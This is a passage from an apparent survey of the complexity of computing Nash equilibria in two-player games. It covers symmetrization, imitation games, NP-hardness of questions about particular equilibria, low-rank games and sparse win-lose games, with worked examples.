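The comparison with linear programming is limited, because Khachiyan's method relies on the fact that the solutions of a linear program form a convex set. The completeness proof shows that two-player games have no comparable property that would make all of them easy, unless every End of the Line problem is easy too. A fast algorithm for all two-player games would also give a fast way to find an end of a path for any pair of circuits, including pairs that cryptographers design to hide it.

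## Symmetric games are as hard as general games for exact equilibria

Finding an exact equilibrium is as hard in symmetric games as in general games, unlike in zero-sum games, where it is easy. Chen and Deng's completeness proof does not show this directly, because its two players represent different parts of the circuit and so its games are not symmetric. However, a short construction turns any m×n game into a symmetric game with m + n strategies per player.

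### Letting the players choose their roles

Suppose two people are about to play the game (A, B), but nobody has decided who will be the row player. Each of them secretly chooses a role and a strategy for that role. If they choose different roles, they play the game and receive the usual payoffs. If they choose the same role, both get nothing. Both people have the same options, so the new game is symmetric. Its payoff matrix for the first player is

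M = [[0, A], [Bᵀ, 0]],

and the second player's matrix is Mᵀ. This construction is called a symmetrization, and M is the block matrix from the complementarity problem. We assume that all payoffs in A and B are positive, since adding a constant to a player's payoffs does not change the equilibria.

Let (p, p) be a symmetric equilibrium of the new game, with p = (a, b), where a contains the row probabilities and b the column probabilities. Against an opponent who plays p, the expected payoff is (Ab)_i for playing row i and (Bᵀa)_j for playing column j.

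Both a and b must be nonzero. If b were zero, both players would always choose the row role and get nothing, but either could earn a positive amount by switching to any column. If a were zero, either could gain by switching to a row.

In an equilibrium every strategy in use is a best response, so Ab takes its largest value at every row in the support of a. Dividing a and b each by its own sum gives mixed strategies x and y. Since Ay is Ab divided by a positive number, the rows in the support of x are best responses to y in the original game. By the same argument, the columns in the support of y are best responses to x, so (x, y) is an equilibrium of (A, B).

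Conversely, if (x, y) is an equilibrium of (A, B) with payoffs u and v, then p = (ux, vy)/(u + v) gives a symmetric equilibrium of the new game, in which every strategy in use earns uv/(u + v). The players choose the role with the higher payoff more often, so a player who chooses it is more likely to find that the other player has chosen it too, which exactly offsets the higher payoff.

For the running example, with A = [[3, 1], [1, 2]] and B = [[1, 2], [3, 1]], the first player's payoffs are:

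| | Top | Bottom | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Left** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Right** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the original equilibrium, x = (2/3, 1/3) and y = (1/3, 2/3). Both players have an expected payoff of 5/3, so each player in the symmetric game chooses each role half the time. This gives p = (1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 1/3). Against p, the expected payoffs are 3/6 + 1/3 for top, 1/6 + 2/3 for bottom, 1/3 + 3/6 for left and 2/3 + 1/6 for right. All four equal 5/6, so (p, p) is an equilibrium. Doubling the first two probabilities in p recovers x, and doubling the last two recovers y.

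If we double the column player's payoffs, x and y stay the same but the column player earns 10/3. The players then choose the column role with probability 2/3, and p becomes (2/9, 1/9, 2/9, 4/9).

The payoffs need to be positive so that neither player wants a clash. If we subtracted 4 from every payoff in A and B, they would all be negative. Both players choosing top would then be an equilibrium, because each would earn 0 and could not earn more by switching, but this equilibrium would give no information about the original game.

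### Asymmetric equilibria are just as hard to find

A symmetric game can have nonsymmetric equilibria that are easier to find than its symmetric ones. In the games based on Morris's polytopes, for example, they are easier for the Lemke–Howson algorithm to find. In a symmetrized game, however, every equilibrium yields an equilibrium of the original game.

Suppose the first player plays (a, b) and the second plays (a′, b′). If a and b′ are both nonzero, rescaling them gives an equilibrium of (A, B), because the first player's rows are best responses to the second player's columns and vice versa. The same is true of a′ and b, as Mehta and colleagues point out. So we only need to show that both vectors are nonzero in at least one of these pairs.

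If b′ = 0, the second player always chooses the row role. The first player then gets zero from any row and a positive payoff from any column, so a = 0 and b is nonzero. Since a′ is also nonzero, the pair (a′, b) gives an equilibrium. If a = 0, the first player always chooses the column role, so the second player chooses only rows and b′ = 0. Again, (a′, b) gives an equilibrium.

The symmetrized running example has three equilibria. One is the symmetric equilibrium (p, p). In the other two, one player always takes the row role and plays x, while the other always takes the column role and plays y. Each player's payoff in these two is 5/3, twice that in the symmetric equilibrium, because the players never take the same role. But we have to solve the original game to find any of the three.

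Finding an equilibrium of a symmetric game is therefore PPAD-complete, whether or not the equilibrium must be symmetric. The reduction turns an n×n game into a symmetric game with 2n strategies, so an algorithm that solved symmetric games with n strategies in time n³ would solve general n×n games in about 8n³.

This equivalence is for exact equilibria. If the players choose each role half the time, a regret of ε in the symmetrized game can correspond to a regret of 4ε in the original one. Jaillet and Farina's approximation algorithm has a better guarantee for symmetric games than anyone had achieved for general games, but because regret can increase in this way, the construction does not turn it into an equally good algorithm for general games.

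### The origins of symmetrization

Symmetrization is older than complexity theory, with two versions appearing in 1950, one by George Brown and John von Neumann and the other by David Gale, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker. In Brown and von Neumann's version, each player chooses one strategy for each role and they play the game in both roles simultaneously, so the payoffs are sums of entries from the two matrices. This requires mn strategies per player, so a 100×100 game would grow to 10,000 strategies, compared with 200 for M.

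Gale, Kuhn and Tucker wanted to turn a zero-sum game into a symmetric game that is also zero-sum. M does not work for this, because A and −A cannot both be positive. If A is positive and B = −A, the row role always wins and the column role always loses, so both players choose the row role, which is an uninformative equilibrium. Gale, Kuhn and Tucker therefore added one more strategy, which wins 1 against every row and loses 1 against every column. Since rows also beat columns, the three kinds of strategy form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors, and the players have to use all three kinds. Dantzig's matrix D has the same form when all entries of b and c are 1.

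The matrix M, which adds only zeros, comes from the 1963 paper by Griesmer, Hoffman and Robinson. *Unit Vector Games* calls the symmetrization of general bimatrix games a folklore result that Gale, Kuhn and Tucker stated for zero-sum games, but Jaillet and Farina credit the reduction to Gale, Kuhn and Tucker.

### Imitation games

Symmetrization shows that symmetric games are at least as hard as general ones. For the converse, we need a way to make an algorithm for general games return a symmetric equilibrium. Andrew McLennan and Rabee Tourky do this in *Imitation Games and Computation* by replacing a symmetric game (C, Cᵀ) with the imitation game (C, I), where I is the identity matrix, so the column player only wants to copy the row player.

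Let (x, y) be an equilibrium of this imitation game. The column player, or imitator, uses only strategies that the row player chooses most often, so the support of y lies within the support of x. The row player uses only best responses to y. Every strategy in the support of y is therefore a best response to y, so (y, y) is a symmetric equilibrium of (C, Cᵀ). Conversely, if (p, p) is a symmetric equilibrium, the imitation game has an equilibrium in which the imitator plays p and the row player mixes evenly over the support of p.

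In chicken, with C = [[0, −1], [1, −10]], an algorithm for bimatrix games may return an equilibrium in which one driver swerves and the other drives straight. The imitation game has no pure equilibrium, because the row player gains by switching when the two actions match, and the imitator gains by switching when they differ. In its only equilibrium, the row player plays each action with probability 0.5 and the imitator swerves with probability 0.9. The imitator's strategy is the symmetric equilibrium strategy of chicken.

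This reduction shows that finding a symmetric equilibrium is in PPAD. Applying it after the symmetrization turns (A, B) into (M, Mᵀ) and then into (M, I), so finding an equilibrium of an imitation game is also PPAD-complete, even though one player only wants to copy the other. The running example becomes a 4×4 imitation game with one equilibrium, in which the row player chooses each strategy with probability 1/4 and the imitator plays (1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 1/3). *Randomness Requirements and Asymmetries in Nash Equilibria* (2023) notes that McLennan and Tourky originally used imitation games to give a simple proof of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which generalises Brouwer's.

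The imitator's equilibrium strategies match the symmetric equilibria exactly, but the number of equilibria can change if the game is degenerate. *Unit Vector Games* gives the example C = [[0, 4, 0], [2, 2, 2], [4, 0, 0]], whose only symmetric equilibrium strategy is (1/2, 1/2, 0). All three strategies earn 2 against it, so the row player in the imitation game can also use the third strategy, as long as it is no more likely than the other two. The imitation game therefore has infinitely many equilibria, and the imitator plays (1/2, 1/2, 0) in all of them.

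### When each payoff matrix is symmetric

A game with A = Aᵀ and B = Bᵀ has symmetric payoff matrices, but its players usually cannot swap roles. In *Zero-Sum Game Techniques for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2017), Czumaj, Fasoulakis and Jurdziński state that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for these games too, and for games where only one matrix is symmetric.

One way to prove the hardness is to combine the choice of roles with Matching Pennies. Take any game (A, B) with positive payoffs, let K be larger than all of them, and let

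R = [[K, A], [Aᵀ, K]] and S = [[−K, B], [Bᵀ, −K]],

where K and −K stand for blocks in which every entry has that value. Both R and S are equal to their own transposes. In the game (R, S), each player chooses either a row or a column of the original game. The first player earns most when both choose the same kind of strategy, and the second player earns least in that case.

Both players must therefore mix rows and columns, as in Matching Pennies. If the second player chose only rows, the first player would choose only rows, and the second player would then prefer columns. The other cases lead to similar contradictions.

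The constant blocks add the same amount to the payoffs of all the first player's rows, so they do not affect which row is best. The same is true of the second player's columns. The rows the first player uses and the columns the second player uses are therefore best responses to each other in (A, B), and rescaling their probabilities gives an equilibrium of that game. The first player's columns and the second player's rows generally do not give an equilibrium, because the first player is then choosing a column but still receives payoffs from A.

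Symmetric matrices alone therefore don't make equilibria easier to find. But if the two matrices are also equal, for example, both players always receive the same payoff, and the cell with the largest entry is an equilibrium.

### Asking for a particular equilibrium

Someone who uses game theory to make predictions may want to know more about a game than one arbitrary equilibrium. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that many natural questions about a game's equilibria are NP-hard, including whether there is a second equilibrium, whether some equilibrium gives both players at least a certain payoff, and whether some equilibrium uses a given set of strategies. The clique reduction we saw earlier proves the result about payoffs. In *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, Conitzer and Sandholm obtain most of these results and several new ones from a single reduction, which always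 produces a symmetric game.

They start from satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of finding values for true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which is true if at least one of its literals (variables or their negations) is true. For a formula with n variables, each player can choose a literal, a variable, a clause or an extra strategy f. The table gives a player's own payoff, where ε is a small positive number.

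| Player's choice | Opponent chooses a literal | Opponent chooses a variable or clause | Opponent chooses f |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Literal** | n − 1, but n − 4 if the two literals contradict each other | n − 4 | 0 |
| **Variable** | n, but 0 if the literal belongs to this variable | n − 4 | 0 |
| **Clause** | n, but 0 if the clause contains the literal | n − 4 | 0 |
| **f** | n − 1 | n − 1 | ε |

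Suppose some assignment makes the formula true, and the opponent plays each of its n true literals with probability 1/n. Playing one of the same literals earns n − 1. Playing a variable earns n, or 0 if the opponent chooses that variable's literal, which has probability 1/n, so it also earns n − 1 on average. Playing a clause earns no more than that, because every clause contains at least one of the opponent's literals. Playing f also earns n − 1, and playing the negation of one of the opponent's literals earns less. Therefore, both players mixing evenly over the true literals is an equilibrium.

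The variables and clauses ensure that no other mixture of literals is an equilibrium. If a player plays the two literals of some variable with total probability below 1/n, the opponent can earn more than n − 1 by choosing that variable. If a player's literals make some clause false, the opponent can earn n by choosing that clause.

But neither player chooses a variable or a clause in equilibrium. Whenever one does and neither chooses f, the payoffs add up to at most 2n − 4. At least one player would then average less than n − 1 against an opponent who doesn't choose f, and would do better by switching to f. If one player chooses f with any positive probability, f is strictly better than any literal for the other. So the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which both players always choose f and earn ε.

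Conitzer and Sandholm illustrate this with the formula "(x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂)", which is true when the two variables have the same value. The game has nine strategies per player and three equilibria. In the first, both players mix evenly over "x₁" and "x₂", in the second they mix evenly over "not x₁" and "not x₂", and in the third they both choose f. If we add the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂", no assignment makes the formula true, and only the third equilibrium remains.

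Several questions about this game are therefore equivalent to asking whether the formula has a solution:

- whether the game has more than one equilibrium
- whether some equilibrium pays each player at least n − 1
- whether the players avoid f in some equilibrium

A player uses the literal x₁ in some equilibrium exactly when the formula has a solution in which x₁ is true. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether a program that searches over supports can safely leave out those that contain a particular strategy.

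Counting the equilibria is also hard, because the game has one more equilibrium than the formula has solutions, and counting those solutions is complete for #P, the class of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has. Finding an arbitrary equilibrium of this game is still easy, because it is an equilibrium for both players to choose f.

The reduction also shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an equilibrium nearly as good as the best one. With 100 variables, an equilibrium that corresponds to a solution pays each player 99, while the other equilibrium pays each player an arbitrarily small ε. A polynomial-time algorithm that guaranteed even a millionth of the highest total payoff could therefore decide whether the formula has a solution.

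Gilboa and Zemel's reduction does not have this consequence. Such ratios are meaningful only if the payoffs are nonnegative, and after adding a constant to make them so, the good equilibria give only slightly higher payoffs than the equilibrium that always exists. For a graph with 10 vertices and a clique of size 3, the payoffs are about 91 and 90.

Imitation games lead to even shorter proofs. McLennan and Tourky (2010), in *Simple complexity from imitation games*, used them to prove stronger versions of several of Gilboa and Zemel's results.

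### Symmetric games with payoffs of 0 and 1

Conitzer and Sandholm's games use several different payoff values. *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games*, by Vittorio Bilò and Marios Mavronicolas, proves the hardness results mentioned earlier for symmetric win-lose games, in which every payoff is 0 or 1.

Their proof begins with a small win-lose game that has no equilibrium with the required property, such as equal probabilities on all the strategies in use. They combine this game with a logical formula to make a larger win-lose game. The small game's equilibria are still equilibria of the larger game, just as both players choosing f was an equilibrium of Conitzer and Sandholm's game. The larger game has other equilibria exactly when the formula has a solution.

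The last step is to make the game symmetric. The matrix M is suitable because it adds only zeros, whereas the two symmetrizations from 1950 introduce other payoffs. However, our proof that M works assumed positive payoffs, and a win-lose game has zeros. Bilò and Mavronicolas showed that a weaker condition is enough, namely that each player has a winning reply to whatever the opponent does. If one player always takes the row role, the other can then still gain by choosing a suitable column. They also proved that win-lose games with this property are as hard to solve as other win-lose games.

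Symmetrization can itself create equilibria with the required property. For example, a symmetrized game always has an asymmetric equilibrium because the players can take different roles. In such cases, Bilò and Mavronicolas add another small game to remove the unwanted equilibria while keeping those that depend on a solution of the formula.

Their method also shows that finding any equilibrium of a symmetric win-lose game is PPAD-hard. It relies on an earlier reduction by Tim Abbott, Daniel Kane and Paul Valiant from general games to win-lose games. Researchers already knew that finding a symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric two-player game was PPAD-hard, but according to Bilò and Mavronicolas, Papadimitriou had listed the complexity of finding an arbitrary equilibrium as an open problem.

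They proved that just deciding whether a game has an odd or even number of equilibria is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has an odd or even number of solutions. The hard games must be degenerate, because a nondegenerate game always has an odd number of equilibria.

### Equilibria in which the players behave differently

Identical players sometimes need to behave differently. For example, two users who both follow a symmetric equilibrium might overload the same website. In 2007 Papadimitriou asked how hard it is to find an equilibrium of a symmetric game in which the players use different strategies. Mehta and colleagues showed that even deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

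A natural way to prove this is to reduce from the problem of deciding whether a game (A, B) has more than one equilibrium, which is known to be NP-complete. An asymmetric equilibrium of the symmetrized game combines the vectors (a, b) and (a′, b′). It can give two equilibria of (A, B), one from a and b′ and the other from a′ and b, but it gives only one if either pair consists of zeros. This happens when one player always takes the row role and the other always takes the column role. Every symmetrized game has equilibria like this, so we can't use the existence of an asymmetric equilibrium to decide whether (A, B) has a second equilibrium.

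Mehta and colleagues needed a symmetric game that would force both players to use both roles. Every symmetric 2×2 game has a pure equilibrium, so they turned to a 3×3 game with the matrix

D = [[0, 4, 0], [2, 0, 4], [3, 2, 0]].

In the only equilibrium of (D, Dᵀ), both players play (2/7, 3/7, 2/7), and each strategy earns 12/7. Mehta and colleagues replace the second strategy with all the rows of (A, B) and the third with all its columns. They then add the payoffs of the original game, scaled to be much smaller than 1, where a row meets a column:

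G = [[0, 4, 0], [2, 0, 4 + A], [3, 2 + Bᵀ, 0]].

Here each number stands for a block of equal entries. Even with the small additions, each player uses the first strategy, at least one row and at least one column in every equilibrium. The vectors a, b, a′ and b′ are therefore all nonzero, and every equilibrium of (G, Gᵀ) contains two equilibria of (A, B).

If the two are the same, both players also divide their probability in the same way between the first strategy, the rows and the columns, so the equilibrium of (G, Gᵀ) is symmetric. If they are different, it is asymmetric. So (G, Gᵀ) has an asymmetric equilibrium exactly when (A, B) has at least two equilibria.

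The running example has one equilibrium, so after scaling it becomes a 5×5 symmetric game with a single, symmetric equilibrium. With M, it also had two asymmetric equilibria. In general, if (A, B) has k equilibria, G produces k symmetric equilibria and k(k − 1) asymmetric ones, one for each ordered pair of different equilibria. Counting the asymmetric equilibria would therefore be enough to work out k, or at least whether it is above 1. Mehta and colleagues conclude that counting the asymmetric equilibria of a symmetric game is #P-complete.

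### A condition that some equilibrium always meets

Questions about particular equilibria are not always NP-hard. Every nondegenerate game has an equilibrium of index +1, so a search for one always has a solution. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* proves that this task is in PPADS and is as hard as any problem in that class. Nobody knows how to reduce every PPADS problem to one in PPAD, so the task may be harder than finding an arbitrary equilibrium.

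The usual proof that equilibrium search is PPAD-hard is not enough here, because it can turn the start of a path, which is not a solution in PPADS, into an equilibrium of index +1. The new proof tracks the sign of the index at every step. It draws the paths in a square and constructs a function whose fixed points have index +1 at the ends of paths and −1 at the starts, apart from the known start. It then converts this function into a complementarity problem, then a symmetric game, and finally an imitation game. Every equilibrium of index +1 in the imitation game identifies the end of a path.

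In a nondegenerate game, an equilibrium has index +1 if and only if we can make it the unique equilibrium by adding strategies that are not best responses to it. In chicken, the two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other drives straight have index +1, while the symmetric equilibrium has index −1. Requiring index +1 can therefore exclude the only symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric game.

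## Restricted classes of games: which are solvable in polynomial time and which stay hard

Zero-sum games can be solved in polynomial time, while solving general two-player games is PPAD-complete. For two kinds of restriction on the payoffs, researchers know almost exactly where the problem becomes hard. The first limits the rank of A + B, the sum of the two players' payoff matrices, which measures how far a game is from zero-sum. Rank 1 games are easy, and rank 3 games are hard. The second requires every payoff to be 0 or 1 and limits the number of 1s in each row and column. Games with at most two are easy, and games with three are hard.

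### Games that are almost zero-sum

A matrix has rank at most r if it is the sum of r matrices of the form abᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is a_i b_j. In 2005 Ravi Kannan and Thorsten Theobald proposed classifying games by the rank of A + B, which is zero for zero-sum games. Chicken has rank 1, since its matrices add up to [[0, 0], [0, −20]]. The running example also has rank 1, although subtracting constants from its columns turns it into a zero-sum game.

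Games of rank 1 can describe simple trade. Suppose a seller chooses a quality a_i, a buyer chooses a quantity b_j, and the price can depend on both in any way. If producing the goods costs α·a_i·b_j and the buyer values them at β·a_i·b_j, the price cancels when we add the two payoffs. This leaves (β − α)a_i b_j, so the game has rank 1.

*Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (Adsul, Garg and colleagues, 2010) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for rank-1 games, answering a question posed by Kannan and Theobald. Adsul, Garg and colleagues later reworked the algorithm with von Stengel in *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (2018). There had been two reasons to doubt that a polynomial-time algorithm existed. When A + B = abᵀ, the term xᵀ(A + B)y in the Mangasarian–Stone program becomes (aᵀx)(bᵀy), and maximising a product of two linear functions under linear constraints is NP-hard in general. The equilibria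 can also be disconnected, as they are in chicken.

### Solving rank-1 games by bisection

Since B = −A + abᵀ, the column player's expected payoff from column j is

−(xᵀA)_j + (aᵀx)b_j.

The algorithm replaces aᵀx with a fixed number λ. The column player then receives what the row player loses, plus a bonus λb_j that depends only on the column. Subtracting λb_j from column j of A leaves the row player's best responses unchanged and makes the game zero-sum, so a linear program can solve it for any given λ. If the solution (x, y) satisfies aᵀx = λ, the bonus was correct, and (x, y) is an equilibrium of the original game.

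In chicken, we can take a = (0, 1) and b = (0, −20), so aᵀx is the probability that the row player drives straight. Fixing λ means charging the column player a fee of 20λ for driving straight. The solutions are:

| λ | Probability that the row player drives straight | Probability that the column player drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 0.05 and 0.55 | 2λ − 0.1 | 0.1 |
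| Above 0.55 | 1 | 0 |

The row player's probability equals λ at 0, 0.1 and 1, which gives the three equilibria of chicken.

To find a suitable λ, the algorithm starts with the interval between the smallest and largest entries of a. Since aᵀx is an average of these entries, it is at least λ at the lower end and at most λ at the upper end. The algorithm tries the midpoint and keeps the half whose ends still satisfy these inequalities. For chicken, the first midpoint is 0.5, where aᵀx = 0.9, so the search continues above 0.5. Another linear program finds no solution in the rest of this row of the table, so the algorithm moves the lower end of the interval to 0.55. The next midpoint is 0.775. In this part of the table aᵀx is always 1, so the same check finds the solution λ = 1, in which the row player drives straight and the column player swerves.

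Bisection works because the equilibria of each zero-sum game form a convex set. Together, these sets form a connected path along which λ never decreases, so aᵀx − λ cannot change sign without passing through zero. In the simplest case, the path consists of straight pieces, and the values of λ where they meet are fractions with polynomially many digits. Two different fractions of this kind cannot be extremely close together, so a polynomial number of halvings isolates one piece.

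The path can have exponentially many pieces, and a rank-1 game can have exponentially many equilibria. Adsul and colleagues give a symmetric example with a_ij = 2pⁱ⁺ʲ above the diagonal, p²ⁱ on it and 0 below it, for any p greater than 2. With p = 3 and two strategies, the matrix is [[9, 54], [0, 81]]. The players are in equilibrium if they both choose the first strategy, both choose the second, or both play (3/4, 1/4). In general, the game has one equilibrium for each nonempty set of strategies, so with 50 strategies it has over 10¹⁵. Bisection finds one of them without computing the others. Following the whole path would find them all, whereas a Lemke–Howson path leads to only one. Adsul and colleagues left open whether finding a second equilibrium of a rank-1 game is NP-hard.

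### Why the method fails at rank 2

If A + B has rank 2, we can remove one of its two terms with the same trick, but the remaining games have rank 1 instead of 0. Their equilibria may be disconnected, and bisection can then follow the wrong ones. For example, the game with A = [[1, −1], [0, 0]] and B = [[1, 0], [2, 0]] has only one equilibrium, top left. We can write B as C + abᵀ with C = [[4, 0], [0, 0]], a = (−3, 2) and b = (1, 0). The correct λ is −3, the value of aᵀx when the row player chooses top.

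The search starts with the interval from −3 to 2 and tries λ = −1/2. The game for this λ has several equilibria, including top left and bottom right. If the solver returns bottom right, aᵀx is 2, which is above λ, so the search moves to the interval from −1/2 to 2. This interval contains no solution. A 2×2 game is easy to solve in other ways, but the example shows that bisection alone does not extend to higher ranks.

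Mehta (2014) proved in *Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard* that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every fixed rank from 3 upwards. Adsul and colleagues, citing only a personal communication from 2019, report that Xi Chen and Dimitris Paparas claim to have proved that rank 2 is also PPAD-hard. No proof seems to have been published since.

### Why rank 3 is hard

Mehta's proof starts from a fixed-point problem on a square grid with three colours, a two-dimensional version of the coloured cube in the original completeness proof. It does not use gates made of players. A circuit that adds, multiplies by constants and takes maximums computes a continuous function of two variables whose fixed points all lie in grid squares where the three colours meet. To handle points near the grid lines, the circuit averages over 16 points on a short diagonal, of which at most two give bad results.

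A linear program then replaces the circuit. Each maximum can be written as x_i = max(0, L_i), where L_i is a linear expression in the inputs and the results of earlier gates. The program requires x_i ≥ 0 and x_i ≥ L_i, and minimises a weighted sum of the x_i so that each is no larger than necessary. Earlier gates need larger weights because raising their values can lower later ones. For example, if x₂ = max(0, 10 − 3x₁), raising x₁ from 0 to 1 lowers the smallest allowed x₂ from 10 to 7. Mehta's formula gives the objective 4x₁ + x₂, so raising x₁ unnecessarily always increases the objective, even after x₂ is lowered.

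The optimality conditions of a linear program have the same either/or form as the equilibrium conditions of a game. In an ordinary linear program, the two blocks of the corresponding matrix cancel, as they do in a zero-sum game. Requiring the circuit's two outputs to equal its two inputs adds two terms of the form abᵀ, and converting the conditions into a game adds a third. The resulting game has rank 3, and its equilibria give fixed points of the original function.

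The same construction would turn a function of one variable into a game of rank 2. But bisection can find a fixed point of such a function in polynomial time, so this does not show that games of rank 2 are hard to solve.

Games of constant rank are still easier to approximate than general games, unless PPAD = P. Kannan and Theobald's algorithm finds an ε-approximate equilibrium of a rank-k game in time roughly (L/ε)ᵏ times a polynomial in the number of strategies, where L is the number of digits in the payoffs. For fixed k this is polynomial in 1/ε, a running time that Chen, Deng and Teng's theorem rules out for general games. Mehta's result was the first to show that a problem with such an approximation scheme could be PPAD-hard to solve exactly.

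A different restriction limits the rank of one payoff matrix instead of the sum. *Bilinear Games* (Garg, Jiang and Mehta, 2011) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for games in which A or B has constant rank. If A has rank k, the row player's expected payoffs Ay depend on only k numbers calculated from y. By Carathéodory's theorem, a mixture of at most k + 1 of the columns in the support of y gives the same k numbers, so some equilibrium uses at most k + 1 columns. For each choice of k + 1 columns, only polynomially many sets of rows can be the best responses to a mixture of them, and a linear program can check each set. The algorithm does not cover all zero-sum games, since their matrices can have any rank.

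### Symmetric games of low rank

In a symmetric rank-1 game, the bisection algorithm may return an asymmetric equilibrium, as it did for chicken. Mehta and colleagues showed how to find a symmetric one in polynomial time. If A + Aᵀ = cdᵀ, then A = K + ½cdᵀ, where K = −Kᵀ. When both players use the strategy x, the payoff from strategy i is

(Kx)_i + ½c_i(dᵀx).

Replacing dᵀx with λ gives each strategy i a fixed bonus of ½λc_i for both players. The new game satisfies the earlier test for symmetric games that are zero-sum in disguise, so a linear program can find its symmetric equilibria, and they form a convex set. Bisection can then find a λ for which one of these equilibria x satisfies dᵀx = λ.

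For chicken, λ is the probability that each driver goes straight, and going straight carries a fixed penalty of 10λ. The payoff from going straight is then 1 − 10λ higher than from swerving, whatever the other driver does. Both drivers therefore go straight when λ is below 0.1 and swerve when it is above 0.1. They can go straight with probability λ only when λ = 0.1, so the search converges to the symmetric equilibrium.

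Mehta showed that finding a symmetric equilibrium is PPAD-hard for symmetric games of rank 6 or more. This follows from the hardness of rank 3 because the symmetrization M = [[0, A], [Bᵀ, 0]] doubles the rank. The sum M + Mᵀ has A + B in one corner, its transpose in the opposite corner and zeros elsewhere. Ranks 2 to 5 remained open. Mehta and colleagues expect them to be hard because the rank-k problem reduces to finding fixed points in k dimensions, which is PPAD-hard when k ≥ 2. But they found no reduction in the other direction, which a proof of hardness would need.

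### Payoffs of 0 and 1

Abbott, Kane and Valiant reduced general games to win-lose games, which shows that win-lose games are as hard to solve as general ones. Their reduction predates the first proofs that general games are PPAD-hard, according to *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011). The win-lose games it produces can have many 1s in each row and column.

Finding an equilibrium is easy when A and B each have at most one 1 in every row and column. We start with any strategy to which the opponent has a winning reply, take that reply, and keep taking winning replies. If we reach a strategy with no winning reply, it forms a pure equilibrium with the strategy before it, because one player is winning and the other cannot win by switching. Otherwise the sequence eventually repeats, and if the repeating part contains k rows and k columns, it is an equilibrium for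 both players to mix evenly over them. Each of these strategies wins with probability 1/k, and no other strategy can do better because it can win against at most one of the opponent's k strategies.

A game is k-sparse if each row and column of each payoff matrix has at most k nonzero entries. Two groups independently found polynomial-time algorithms for 2-sparse win-lose games. One group also proved PPAD-hardness for 10-sparse games with more varied payoffs, and other researchers later proved it for win-lose games with about log n nonzero entries per row and column. Batziou, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) settled the remaining values of k for win-lose games in *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games*, which proves that 3-sparse win-lose games are PPAD-hard.

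### From circuits to 3-sparse games

Batziou and colleagues turn Pure-Circuit, the simplified circuit problem, into a polymatrix game with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2. Each player has two actions, affects the payoffs of at most two others, and has a payoff that depends on at most two others. The players form two groups, and each player interacts only with members of the other group. Against each neighbour, each of a player's actions gives a nonzero payoff for at most one of the neighbour's two actions.

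An earlier reduction by Deligkas and colleagues uses only payoffs of 0 and 1 from the start, but a player's total payoff in it can be the sum of six 1s. Using that approach here would lead to at least seven nonzero entries in some rows. Batziou and colleagues could reduce the six 1s to three, but that would still give four nonzero entries.

In the next step, the row player represents one group and the column player the other. Each player has n clients, 2n strategies for those clients' actions, and n + 2 extra strategies. The extra strategies make each player choose all clients with equal probability. For each client of the column player, the row player has an extra row that earns 8 whenever the column player chooses that client. In equilibrium the row player uses all the extra rows, so these rows must earn the same expected payoff, which requires the column player to choose each client equally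 often. The column player's extra strategies have the same effect on the row player.

Chen and Deng needed exponentially large stakes to keep their players' probabilities nearly equal. Here a stake of 8 is enough because the payoffs of the clients' game do not affect the extra rows that earn 8. In each payoff matrix, a row for a client's action has at most two nonzero entries from the clients' game and one from the extra columns, so the game is 3-sparse. All its payoffs are 0, 1, 2 or 8.

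The remaining steps replace large payoffs with more strategies. Suppose the row player's payoffs in some column are 1, 2 and 8. The reduction replaces the column with two new ones and adds two rows. One new row has a payoff of 2 against the first new column, and the other has a payoff of 1 against the second. The row player mixes these rows only if the second column is twice as likely as the first. A payoff of 4 in the second column then contributes as much to the row player's average as 8 in the first, so the reduction can replace the 8 with a 4. If the columns have probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, for example, both payoffs contribute 0.8. Other new strategies ensure that the column player uses the new columns only when the original column would have been a best response.

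Doing this twice reduces 8 to 2, but a third time would not help because the new rows contain a 2. Batziou and colleagues therefore use another construction, with three equally likely columns, to replace each 2 with two 1s. A row with two 2s would then have four 1s, so they first combine the two 2s into one by adding a column whose probability is the sum of the two original columns' probabilities. Applying these steps to both players' payoffs leaves only 0s and 1s, with at most three 1s in each row and column. The result also holds for approximate equilibria if the allowed regret is 1/nᶜ for a large enough constant c.

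Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for 3-sparse symmetric games with payoffs of 0, 1, 2 and 8. The proof symmetrizes the intermediate games with these payoffs, which works because each player can always earn a positive payoff by choosing a suitable reply. Each row and column of the symmetrization M contains the entries of one row or column of A or B, plus zeros, so M is as sparse as the original game.

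Sparsity can help if some equilibrium also has small supports. The running time of an ordinary search over supports has an exponent of n that grows with the support size k. Batziou and colleagues report that, for sparse games, Hermelin and coauthors found an algorithm that keeps this exponent fixed, although its running time still grows quickly with k.

### Planar win-lose games

We can draw a win-lose game as a graph with a point for each row and column and an arrow from each strategy to every winning reply. The game is planar if we can draw this graph without arrows crossing. Louigi Addario-Berry, Neil Olver and Adrian Vetta showed that every planar win-lose game has a uniform equilibrium, in which each player gives the same probability to every strategy they use. They also showed that an algorithm can find one in polynomial time. Datta and coauthors later reduced the memory needed to a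 logarithmic amount and extended the result to some other classes of graphs.

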